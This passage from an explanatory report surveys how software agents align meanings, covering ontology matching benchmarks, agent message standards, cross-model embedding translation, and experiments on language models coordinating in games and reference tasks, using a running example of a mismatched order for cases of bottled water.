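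Finally, a program called a reasoner can work out what follows if the correspondences are true. Suppose the buyer's ontology states that every case holds exactly 24 bottles, and the supplier's states that every case holds exactly 12. If the two "case" terms are treated as equivalent, no case can satisfy both statements, and the reasoner will flag the problem. But it can't use a rule that nobody wrote down, and a firm that has only sold one size of case may see no need to record it.

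### A small alignment for the bottles

Here is what a matcher might return for the two water firms, with every relation an equivalence.

| Buyer's term | Supplier's term | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| still water | still water | 1.00 | yes |
| list price | list price | 1.00 | yes |
| case | case | 1.00 | no |
| sparkling water | carbonated water | 0.91 | yes |
| delivery date | dispatch date | 0.86 | no |

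An expert's answer key contains the three correct rows and one equivalence that the matcher missed, between "product code" and "item number". Precision is the share of the matcher's correspondences that are right, which is 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of the key that the matcher found, which is 3/4 = 0.75. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.67.

The usual way to remove wrong matches is to drop those with low confidence. A threshold of 0.90 removes the wrong match between delivery and dispatch, which raises precision to 0.75. It keeps the wrong match for "case" because the names are identical. An order for 100 cases would pass through the alignment unchanged, and the supplier would ship 1,200 bottles instead of 2,400.

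Precision and recall also give this error the same weight as any other. If the matcher returned 200 correspondences and "case" was the only wrong one, precision would be 0.995, but every order would still arrive at half the intended size.

Real confidence scores have similar problems. *The Science Data Lake* (2026), which links research papers to 13 ontologies, reports a hand check of 300 matches. All 50 with a similarity of at least 0.95 were equivalent. Of the 100 between 0.85 and 0.95, 51 were equivalent and 49 were related terms with different meanings, like delivery and dispatch. In an OAEI test on recycling and materials, every match that the matcher Matcha rated with its highest confidence was wrong.

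The water firms need a rule for converting numbers, which neither equivalence nor any of the other relations can express. The supplier's quantity is twice the buyer's, and the supplier's price per case is half the buyer's, so the order becomes 200 cases at $15, and the total is still $3,000. According to OAEI's *Complex track* (2026), complex correspondences can include conversions like this, as well as logical conditions. For example, "accepted paper" in one ontology may correspond to "paper with a decision of acceptance" in another. Only Matcha attempted the conference version of this task in 2025, and none of its complex correspondences were correct.

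### A real case of one word with two meanings

*Consistency Is Not Coherence* (Rovai, 2026) describes a real error much like the one over "case". Rovai aligned two ontologies used in Britain. Defence and security systems use the first to exchange information about people, events and places. The second underlies the National Digital Twin, a project to model the country's infrastructure. Both have the term "event". In the first, an event lasts for some time and has participants. In the second, an event is an instant without participants, and a happening with participants is called an "activity".

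LogMap, a well-established matcher, and a simpler version of it both equated the two events. Rovai also asked two language models about 12 pairs of terms. One got 6 right, and the other, fine-tuned on the defence ontology, got 7. Both language models accepted the match between the events.

Rovai then tested whether a logical check would catch bad correspondences. An expert had listed 13 pairs as close matches. Rovai treated them all as equivalences and merged the ontologies. The merged ontology was consistent, meaning that all its statements could be true together, but 100 more classes, including "witness" and "customer", could no longer have any members. A consistency check misses this problem because the statements can all be true even if those classes are empty. Firms need to check for coherence instead, which requires that every class could have at least one member.

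All 100 failures came from a single correspondence. Its target was one of 39 classes in the second ontology that could not have any members even before the merger. Replacing that target with a broader class made all 100 usable again.

Matchers usually delete correspondences that cause such trouble. Rovai's method first tries to weaken them, for example by stating that every "entity" in the defence ontology is an "individual" in the other, but not the reverse. A reasoner checks each step. The method produced 21 one-way statements that made no additional class empty. It started from the expert's list, which already paired "event" with "activity", so it corrects the logic of known pairs but does not find the pairs itself.

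### How well language models match ontologies

The 2025 OAEI contest had 20 systems and 12 kinds of test, called tracks. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports the following F1 scores for Agent-OM, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024 on these tracks.

| Track | Agent-OM | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 0.92 | 0.94 (Matcha) |
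| Conference | 0.61 | 0.65 (ALIN) |
| Circular economy | 0.60 | 0.65 (LogMap) |
| Digital humanities | 0.43 | 0.64 (Matcha) |
| Archaeology in four languages | 0.33 | 0.33 (Agent-OM) |

A program that matches only identical names scores 0.77 on the anatomy track, which makes the anatomy score less impressive. Of the anatomy pairs with different names, Agent-OM found 70 percent and Matcha found 82 percent. On the conference track, 8 of Agent-OM's 21 alignments were logically incoherent, while LogMap, which checks its alignments for logical consistency, had none.

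Language models have done well when used only to check correspondences that a conventional matcher is unsure of. Lushnei et al. (2026) take this approach, which ranked in the top two overall on the 2025 biomedical track. LogMap-LLM, a version of LogMap with a language model added, had the best F1 on two of that track's five tasks when systems got no training examples. Agent-OM ran on the same track with a much smaller model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, and scored between 0.21 and 0.75. Qiang and colleagues found that this model could treat "A is a kind of B" and "B is a kind of A" as a contradiction, although together they mean that A and B are equivalent.

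In the track closest to the bottle order, matchers link industrial product classifications. The answer key for two of these, GPC and UNSPSC, contains 19,620 correspondences, of which 17,738 are overlaps and only 255 are equivalences. The best average F1 across five such tasks was 0.09, or 0.13 with credit for partly correct relations. According to OAEI's *Overview & Interpretation*, most of the systems have limited support for relations other than equivalence. MDMapper, the best system on this track, was an exception but still did badly.

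Neither Agent-OM nor LogMap-LLM entered this track, so the scores don't show how language models would do. Other evidence isn't encouraging. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* cites a 2024 study in which Macilenti and colleagues applied a prompting method that had worked on OAEI tests to a larger, unpublished alignment. The method lost most of its accuracy and failed on pairs where one term was broader than the other. *LLM Driven Justified Ontology Alignment* (2026) found that language models proposed good matches for terms with similar names but were weaker at telling meanings apart and at using an ontology's structure.

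Matchers generally rely heavily on names. OAEI's pharmacogenomics track uses records that link drugs, genes and effects but have no names of their own, and no system matched them at full scale. When the organisers added names, LogMap matched the records, but changing the drugs and genes linked to them did not affect its results. A matcher that works this way would pair "case" with "case" even if both firms had recorded how many bottles a case holds.

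Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues think the leading systems' results have plateaued. That may not hold for current language models, since GPT-4o was more than two years old by late 2026. OAEI's *2026 Campaign* (2026) repeats the track on relations beyond equivalence and adds one on defence and security ontologies. Most of OAEI's answer keys are public and may be in newer models' training text, which could inflate those models' scores.

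OAEI also tests how much a person could help. In its interactive track, a simulated user confirms or rejects the correspondences that a matcher submits. With perfect answers, the F1 of one matcher, ALIN, rose from 0.67 to 0.79 on the conference ontologies after 187 requests. When the user was wrong 30 percent of the time, F1 fell to 0.57, lower than with no help.

### Learning an alignment through interaction

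When two negotiating firms have no expert to ask, their agents can still learn from how their exchanges go. In 2006 Jurriaan van Diggelen and colleagues presented ANEMONE, an early method of this kind. Each agent keeps its own ontology, and the two build a small shared vocabulary only as they need it. When an agent can't express a concept in shared words without losing too much meaning, it defines the concept in words the other already knows. If that isn't possible, it shows the other agent examples that do and don't fall under the concept, and the other agent learns to tell them apart.

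For Van Diggelen and colleagues, successful communication is sound, meaning that the receiver concludes nothing that the sender's message doesn't support, and lossless, meaning that the receiver learns as much as its own ontology can express. Their method needs examples that both agents can inspect, and it needs agents to treat a word as private until one of them has explained it. Two agents that both use English would probably assume that they already meant the same thing by "case" and never start the procedure.

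In *An interaction-based approach to semantic alignment*, Manuel Atencia and Marco Schorlemmer (2012) match vocabularies using the course of the dialogue instead of examples. Each agent has a model of which messages can come at each stage. When an unfamiliar message arrives, the agent assumes that it matches one of the messages expected at that point, and records which assumptions led to dialogues that finished properly. The only feedback the agents need is whether a dialogue finished properly. Atencia and Schorlemmer tested the approach in simulations.

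*Vocabulary Alignment in Openly Specified Interactions* (Paula Chocron and Schorlemmer, 2020) drops the fixed stages from the interaction, so agents share only the rules of the task. Suppose one rule is that nobody orders the same product twice in a conversation. If an Italian buyer's agent has already ordered still water and then asks for "frizzante", the supplier's agent can conclude that "frizzante" doesn't mean still water. Agents become less confident in interpretations that would break a rule, so nobody has to tell them whether they understood. The simulations measured how well agents could learn an alignment from scratch or repair a faulty one.

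Both methods can distinguish only meanings that affect the dialogue. A 12-bottle case and a 24-bottle case fit the same place in an order and obey the same rules about what can follow what. The water firms' agents would therefore finish every dialogue properly and grow more confident that they meant the same thing, even if one meant 12 bottles and the other meant 24. A finished dialogue isn't safe sensing for the number of bottles, in the terms of Goldreich, Juba and Sudan's theory.

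Jérôme Euzenat's alignment repair games give agents better feedback. One agent uses a correspondence to translate its class for an object into the other agent's terms, and the other checks whether the object belongs to the resulting class. If it doesn't, they delete the correspondence or replace it with a weaker one. In *Interaction-based Ontology Alignment Repair with Expansion and Relaxation*, Euzenat (2017) started simulated agents with random alignments. The agents eventually stopped making mistakes, and all their remaining correspondences were correct. They also came closer to a complete alignment if they could propose new correspondences when they deleted old ones.

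Euzenat, Line van den Berg and Atencia later analysed the game in formal logic. They proved that the repairs are correct but incomplete, so agents can miss some of what a failure implies.

One round of this game would expose the problem with "case". The supplier's agent would present a box of 12, the buyer's agent would deny that it was a case, and they would drop the correspondence. But both agents would have to examine the same box, or a record of how many bottles it holds.

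### What message standards settle

Agent developers have put more effort into standardising messages than into aligning ontologies. KQML, from the early 1990s, defined message types called performatives, such as "ask" and "tell". Its successor, FIPA ACL, gave every message a formal structure, with fields for sender, receiver and content. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, call it the first organised effort to standardise communication across the wider agent community.

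A FIPA ACL message could also name the ontology that its content used. Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* that this label gave the receiver no way to align the sender's ontology with a different one.

FIPA also defined messages by what agents believe and intend. To send an "inform" message, for example, an agent has to believe its content. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that an outside observer can't check an agent's beliefs, and so can't tell whether the agent follows the standard. According to *Beyond Message Passing*, the formal ontologies made both languages hard to scale and awkward to combine with web software.

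Current standards are lighter than earlier ones. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents find each other and hand over tasks. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) report in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that both are now under the Linux Foundation and that more than 150 organisations have adopted A2A. An A2A agent publishes a card describing its abilities, and each task moves through a fixed set of states.

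Developers can add a schema, which specifies the fields a message must have and the values each may take. If the water order were sent as a structured message, a schema could check only some things about it.

| Field | Value | What the schema can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| quantity | 100 | it is a whole number above zero | 100 of what |
| unit | case | it is on the list of allowed units | how many bottles |
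| price | 30 USD | it is a number with a known currency | per case or in total |
| date | 14 December 2026 | it is a real date | dispatch or delivery |

This message is valid whether a case holds 12 bottles or 24. A stricter schema could require a "bottles per case" field, which would expose the difference, but whoever wrote the schema would have to know that case sizes vary.

A field can also link to a published definition. In JSON-LD, a format for linked data, a message can tie each field name to a web address that identifies the term. "Price" in one firm's messages and "cost" in another's can then point to the same entry in a public vocabulary such as Schema.org. The link shows which definition the sender intends, but it doesn't prevent misunderstanding if the definition is loose. If "case" links to "a package containing several units", the supplier can still send a case of 12 when the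 buyer expects a different number.

Much of the content is also still in ordinary language. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, explain that an agent using MCP reads a prose description to decide which tool to call and with what values. They observe that this makes agents more flexible but brings back the ambiguity that older formal languages tried to avoid. *Beyond Message Passing* compares 18 protocols and finds that most have increasingly mature rules for delivery and format but few ways to ask for clarification or confirm what a message meant. Developers have to build these into prompts and custom software.

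### A proposal for a semantic layer

Fleming and colleagues propose adding those means to the protocols themselves. All four work for Cisco, which sells networking equipment and has a commercial interest in new network standards. One of them, Luca Muscariello, is the first author of SLIM, a messaging protocol that the proposal builds on.

Under the proposal, two agents begin with a handshake in which one lists the sets of definitions it supports, such as "supply chain, version 1.0", the other chooses one, and both commit to it. Software on the receiving side then checks each message against those definitions. If a value is missing or could mean several things, the software sends a formal query before the agent acts. For example, it would query a request for a flight to "New York", because the city has more than one airport.

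Fleming and colleagues first published the idea in November 2025 and later tested it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemma 4. They used about 2,000 general-knowledge questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous, and 330 flight requests, 57 of them ambiguous. In one condition the model had to guess, and in another it could choose to ask a clarifying question in ordinary language. In the third it used the semantic layer, which also gave it a list of possible values. The table shows the percentage of ambiguous requests that each model got right.

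| Requests | Model | Guessing | Free to ask | Semantic layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Claude | 35 | 44 | 52 |
| Questions | Gemma | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| Flights | Claude | 0 | 67 | 72 |
| Flights | Gemma | 16 | 75 | 88 |

The layer gained 5 to 13 points over a model that was free to ask. Fleming and colleagues emphasise its gain of 13 to 72 points over guessing. On the ambiguous flight requests, the layer also needed one call to the model instead of about three. On unambiguous questions, Claude did slightly better when free to ask (73 percent) than with the layer (69 percent).

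A further test with Claude removed only the list of possible values. In a sample of 300 questions, accuracy on the ambiguous ones fell from 51 to 35 percent, below the 41 percent for asking freely, while accuracy on ambiguous flight requests stayed at 72 percent. Fleming and colleagues explain that noticing a question's second meaning takes knowledge of the subject, whereas anyone can notice that a request doesn't mention an airline.

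"100 cases at $30" is more like the questions than the flights, because nothing in it is obviously missing. The layer would probably help only if someone had already listed 12 and 24 as possible case sizes. The test also made both kinds of asking easier, because a program that knew the right answer replied to every query. A supplier's agent that was sure all cases held 12 bottles might reply that "case" just means a case, without giving the number of bottles.

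### Fixed standards or negotiated meanings

A fixed standard can solve the bottle problem. Under the GS1 system behind shop barcodes, a 12-bottle case and a 24-bottle case of the same water have different item numbers. If the order gave the item number instead of the word "case", the agents wouldn't have to work out which pack was meant, as long as both firms' records attached that number to the same pack. Developers can also test their software against a standard once and reuse it with every partner, while negotiating meanings takes extra messages each time.

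Independent firms can't be made to adopt the same standard. GPC, UNSPSC, ETIM and eClass all classify products, and OAEI tests matchers on them because they differ so much. Rovai's two ontologies are both used in Britain and come from the same modelling tradition, yet they define events differently. A firm that has built its records around one standard also has to pay to move to another, and its trading partners may not all want the same one.

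Standards also cover only what their designers foresaw. Suppose a buyer wants a wedding couple's names on half the bottles in each case. The order form probably has no field for this, but two language models could settle it in a few sentences, much as pairs of models work out how to describe positions when they solve a maze together. KQML and FIPA ACL relied on ontologies written in advance and had no comparable way to handle a new topic.

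A compromise is to let agents agree on new formats during a conversation. Two of the nine protocols that Sander and colleagues examined can negotiate schemas this way. One of them, Agora, comes from researchers who argue that no protocol can be versatile, cheap to run and easy to adopt at once. Sander and colleagues therefore expect several layers of protocols to coexist in the long run.

Firms could divide message content in a similar way. Quantities, prices and item numbers recur in every order, so they belong in fixed fields, while agents can discuss unusual requests in ordinary language. A word like "case" is risky because it seems too familiar to need discussion. Firms could therefore require any order in units larger than a single item to also give the total number of items. The buyer's agent would then have to write "100 cases, 2,400 bottles", and if the supplier's cases held a different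 number of bottles, its software could reject the order before anyone loaded a truck.

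## Measurements of what separately trained models already share

A matcher compares what two firms have written down, but much of an agent's understanding of a word is in its language model's parameters. A neural network turns each text or image into long lists of numbers, called representations or embeddings. If separately trained models represent things in similar ways, their agents may need less help to understand each other.

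### How researchers compare representations

To compare two models, researchers give both the same items and compare how each model arranges them relative to one another. The numbers themselves can't usefully be compared one by one, because one model may use 768 numbers for a sentence and another 2,560, and the first number in one list doesn't correspond to the first number in the other.

One measure compares only close neighbours. For each item, it finds the k nearest other items in each model and calculates the share that appears on both lists. Suppose k is 2, and the items nearest to "still water" are "sparkling water" and "flavoured water" in the buyer's model, and "sparkling water" and "juice" in the supplier's. The lists share one neighbour out of two, so "still water" scores 0.5. The final score is the average over all items. With n items, unrelated models would average k/(n − 1),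 or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 items. Another common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items, near and far.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues used such measures to support the "Platonic representation hypothesis". It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some models are trained on text and others on images.

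Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two problems with the evidence that separately trained models share representations. Measures like CKA give unrelated wide networks a positive score. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deep networks have more chances to score high by luck.

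To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items in one model, so that each picture was paired with a random caption, and recalculated the highest score each time. They set τ to the score that only about 5 percent of shuffles exceeded. A raw score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, if τ is 0.30, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction for choosing the best layers could have removed the trend in CKA, so they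 consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

Models that process only text show a similar pattern. In *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared text encoders from Mistral and OpenAI. Text encoders turn a whole passage into one embedding. In one collection, the two encoders' distances correlated above 0.8 for similar texts, but the correlation fell to about zero for very different texts. For example, two such encoders might give similar distances between passages about still and sparkling water, but different distances from either passage to one about mortgages.

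### Translating without paired examples

If two encoders arrange texts similarly enough, a program should be able to translate one's embeddings into the other's without seeing any text in both forms. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built such a program, called vec2vec. They gave it embeddings of a million text passages from each encoder, with no passage in common. It learns to convert both kinds of embedding into a shared format and back, and its training has four aims:

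- A second network, which learns to spot fakes, shouldn't be able to tell translated embeddings from real ones.
- An embedding that goes into the shared format and back should come out unchanged.
- So should an embedding that goes to the other encoder's format and back.
- Translation should preserve how similar the embeddings are to each other.

In the test, vec2vec translated embeddings of new passages. A translation counted as correct if its nearest match among 8,192 candidates was the other encoder's embedding of the same passage. Depending on the encoders, 82 to 100 percent were correct. Three of the five main encoders shared a base network, BERT, and their embeddings already matched at least 99 percent of the time without translation. The lowest scores came from encoders with different base networks, and those scores are more informative.

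Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, called vec2vec "expensive and unstable". Jha and colleagues had kept the best of several training runs because some failed. But Dar's simpler method strengthened their main finding. It sorts each encoder's embeddings into about 20 clusters and pairs up the clusters by how similar each is to the rest. It then finds and refines a transformation, close to a rotation, that lines them up. For the same encoders, it was correct 96 to 100 percent of the time. It needed 60,000 passages and under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needed one to seven days on a graphics processor.

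Both methods learned from two random samples of the same collection of questions and Wikipedia passages. When Jha and colleagues tried vec2vec on medical records without retraining it, it correctly matched embeddings from encoders with different base networks only 1 to 60 percent of the time. Two firms' records would also differ in content, and Chen and colleagues argue that a single transformation is unreliable when collections only partly overlap. Their method starts from a few known pairs and works outwards through close neighbours. With 15 pairs, it found over 90 percent of the matches between Mistral's and OpenAI's embeddings of one collection.

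### Why similar geometry doesn't settle reference

A translation can be close to the right embedding and still pick out the wrong text. When Jha and colleagues translated embeddings from an encoder called GTR to one called E5, the translations from vec2vec and from a simpler method both had an average similarity of 0.83 to the correct embeddings. But vec2vec found the right passage 84 percent of the time, and the simpler method almost never did. This may be because all of an encoder's embeddings have a large component in common, as Dar measured, so even a wrong embedding can be similar to the right one.

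Matching by distance can also leave two candidates tied. Suppose there are only three products, and both firms' models place still water equally far from sparkling and flavoured water. Swapping sparkling and flavoured leaves every distance unchanged, so we can't tell from the distances which is which. This is a small version of Putnam's permutation argument. Thousands of passages rarely form such a symmetrical pattern, which may be why translation works as well as it does.

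Even a perfect translation would match texts, not the things they refer to. It would pair "a case of water" in one model with "a case of water" in the other, just as the ontology matcher equated "case" with "case". Both models may place the phrase near "crate" and "pallet" even though one firm's records list 24 bottles per case and the other's list 12. An agent that looks up the number in a private record while it works can't learn from its model's geometry that its partner's record differs.

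### Focal points

Two agents that can't consult each other may still coordinate if one option stands out to both. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. In the lever game used to test Other-Play, one lever stands out because its reward is different. Language models can also use the meanings of labels, which gives them more ways both to coordinate and to choose differently.

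*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests models with a game in which one lever paid slightly more than the others and another was marked with a big red arrow. Either lever would have worked if both players had chosen it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the marked lever in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-paying one.

### Language models meeting for the first time

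Most of Hayler and colleagues' games have no obvious focal point. In Cat & Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which. Both gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light that Bob sees, or leave it off, without penalty. She can also remove the wall for a penalty of 5, which guarantees a total of 5, or end the game for a payoff of 1. Bob can decline to guess and collect 0.5.

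The light could mean either animal. If Alice uses it and Bob guesses her meaning correctly with probability p, their average score is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. This beats the guaranteed 5 only if p is above 0.75. Since p is 0.5 for two strangers with no reason to prefer either code, Alice should remove the wall.

The table shows average scores for "code agents", which write a program that can play both roles. Hayler and colleagues used five models from late 2025: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. In the ten-round game, players can establish a code as they go. In the version of Tiny Hanabi shown, one player's move can signal a card. A working code scores 10, and a safe move scores 8. In the narrow tunnel, two players must swap ends through a passage with room for one, and they lose a point each turn.

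| Game | Self-play | Same model, separate programs | Different models | Different models, with shared rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 4.46 |
| Ten-round version | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 | 36.23 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 7.10 |
| Narrow tunnel | −11.47 | −24.20 | −21.83 | −15.96 |

In Cat & Dog, many programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant a cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so an unlit bulb meant a cat. Alphabetical order worked much better in Tiny Hanabi, where nearly all the programs used move A for card 1 and move C for card 2. Alphabetical order could still fail if the agents read their instructions in different languages, since in German, for example, "dog" (*Hund*) comes before "cat" (*Katze*).

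Using the same model on both sides doesn't guarantee coordination either. Gemini 3 Pro's separately written Cat & Dog programs always scored 10 together, but Claude Opus 4.5's averaged −7.50.

Hayler and colleagues also tested "text agents", which choose one move at a time instead of writing a program. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 percent of the time. When the researchers told it that Bob was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5 percent of the time, apparently assuming that the copy would read the light the same way. As Bob, however, it did not read the light consistently.

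More capable models weren't reliably better. The small Qwen3-14B usually removed the wall, but the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always used the light. Among newer models at their highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74 percent of the time, Grok 4.5 49 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 11 percent.

A short rule in every agent's instructions helped most in Cat & Dog. It told agents to avoid any signalling convention that they could replace with an equivalent one. With this rule, all 16 pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 as text agents scored exactly 5 in every game. Giving agents examples of good play in other games helped less reliably. But the rule discouraged useful conventions. In the ten-round game, GPT-5.2's score when paired with itself fell from 82.71 to 50.00, because Alice kept spending points to reveal the answer instead of establishing a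 code. The rule also lowered the code agents' scores in Tiny Hanabi.

An automated search found a shorter rule against actions that are good only if the partner "infers one specific unstated rationale". An order for "100 cases" instead of 2,400 bottles would break this rule, because it works only if the supplier infers the right case size.

Text agents did well when they could rely on resemblance. They matched human results in Hint–Guess, a game in which one player shows a card from their own hand to indicate a card in the other player's hand. They mostly used the same strategies as people, such as showing an unfamiliar card to indicate the one card that the familiar hints wouldn't fit.

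### Conventions in larger groups

The naming game tests whether a group can settle on a word when its members interact only in pairs. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each choose a word at the same time. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't, and then each sees what the other chose. No agent sees the whole group or has any incentive to bring it to a consensus.

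Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed in 2025 that groups of language models playing this game can settle on one word. They also found that a group can favour a particular word even when its members, tested alone, have no preference. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, then varied the group size, using four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of words. Players gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch.

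Each agent remembered its last five encounters, which allows 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each memory, then used these probabilities to run the simulations. This let them study groups of thousands of agents without calling the model for every move, and the results closely matched those from runs that did call it.

Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", groups of 3 settled on "African" 60 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for groups of 10, 98 percent for groups of 100 and 100 percent for groups of 1,000. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group. This luck averages out as groups grow, so the outcome depends more on how the model responds to its memories.

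This also explains how a group can develop a preference that its members lack. If agents begin by choosing A and B equally often, but choose A 60 percent of the time after a mismatch, the group will drift towards A. The drift can also reverse an initial preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

Both words earned the same points, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger groups choose better conventions. Larger groups also don't always reach a consensus. For two pairs of words, large groups of Llama 3.1 agents often kept using both words.

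Every group consisted of copies of one model. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups of QwQ-32B or Phi-4 agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 agents settled on "his", although all four models started with similar preferences. Agents from two firms could therefore follow conflicting conventions when they met, like populations with different codes in Lewis's game.

### A shared tendency is not an agreement

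Agents can also make the same choice without any convention. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on one model started work on a computer game at the same time. Eighteen of them chose the name "mvp-game-loop" for a branch, which is a named line of work in a shared code repository.

This would have been a success in the naming game, but agents doing separate work need separate branches, and using one name for all of them can mix up their changes. The 18 agents shared a tendency but had no agreement. People follow a convention because they expect others to, whereas these agents could have arrived at the name without considering each other. One way to distinguish the two is to tell an agent that the others have chosen another name. An agent following a convention should switch to that name, while one that needs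 its own branch should avoid it.

Some tasks require agents to do different things. In the narrow tunnel, one player has to wait while the other goes through. Claude Opus 4.5's programs scored −5.00 when one program played both roles, but −68.33 when separately written programs were paired. Anthropic saw a similar problem when agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. Each agent sent requests many times a second to try to get its own jobs through, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

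Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these did, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all use the same model. If the two water firms' agents did run on the same model, they might both assume that a case holds 24 bottles, and the order would go through correctly unless either firm's records said otherwise. But if ten buyers' agents ran on that model, they might all ask the supplier for the same delivery slot.

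## Experiments on pairs of models identifying objects and places

Agents built on the same model may give a branch the same name out of habit, but this helps less with things that have no usual name. Zeng and colleagues tested pairs on pictures of baskets, in a text-chat version of Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's tangram experiment. A director saw twelve baskets in a particular order and described them one at a time. A matcher saw the same baskets mixed with a few decoys and had to put the twelve in the director's order. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets, in a new order each time, and could exchange any number of messages.

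People and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played both roles, in 89 pairs. Accuracy is the share of baskets that the matcher placed correctly.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Human | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Human | GPT-5.2 | 22 | below 80% | −1.1 points (not significant) |

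Human pairs reached over 90 percent accuracy by the fourth round and used about 75 fewer words with each round. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents fell to 77 percent accuracy. They used about 1,355 words in the first round, roughly three times as many as the human pairs, and 1,384 in the fourth.

Psychologists call partners' tendency to reuse each other's words for an object lexical entrainment. By the third round, one human pair was calling a basket the "scary rodent". GPT-5.2 directors also reused words. At least 60 percent of the content words in their descriptions had appeared in the previous round. But they didn't shorten their descriptions to a few words. In the fourth round, one director was still describing a picnic basket by its boxy shape, its hinged lid, the side the lid opened on and its tall central handle.

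The transcripts suggest that accuracy fell because GPT-5.2 directors in later rounds sometimes described the baskets out of order or described the wrong one. One human matcher asked many questions about the band around a basket and placed it correctly in the first two rounds. In the third, the director described a basket shaped like a cat's head instead, so the human placed that one. In a pair of GPT-5.2 agents, the director made the same kind of mistake, but the matcher somehow placed the right basket. A correct placement therefore doesn't prove that both agents linked the description to the same basket.

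Some of the decline may come from the set-up. Zeng and colleagues set GPT-5.2's reasoning to "none" so that it would reply quickly. Each round's instructions also included the line "Previous round feedback shows DIFFERENT baskets", but the baskets were the same twelve in a new order. An agent that took this line literally had no reason to reuse a label, although GPT-5.2 repeated most of its wording anyway. The human pairs were also a careful group, since Zeng and colleagues offered places to 53 pairs and got usable data from 32.

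### Other settings and mixed pairs

Zeng and colleagues then tried other settings with pairs of agents, but ran each only once or twice. The table gives accuracy in each round, on the assumption that the paper names the director first, as it does elsewhere.

| Pair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 pairs in the main experiment | 92.2 | 90.1 | 84.4 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5.2, simpler instructions | 100.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
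| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 100.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 91.7 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 91.7 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0 | 41.7 | 50.0 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |

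In a single run, one basket changes accuracy by 8.3 points, so most of the changes in the three rows with reasoning amount to one basket. Zeng and colleagues see no evidence of common ground in those rows because accuracy didn't rise steadily. But a pair that starts with 11 or 12 baskets right has almost no room to improve, and accuracy in those rows doesn't decline steadily as it did in the main experiment. With so few runs, it's hard to tell whether the main pairs failed to build common ground or GPT-5.2 loses its place in a list when it does little reasoning.

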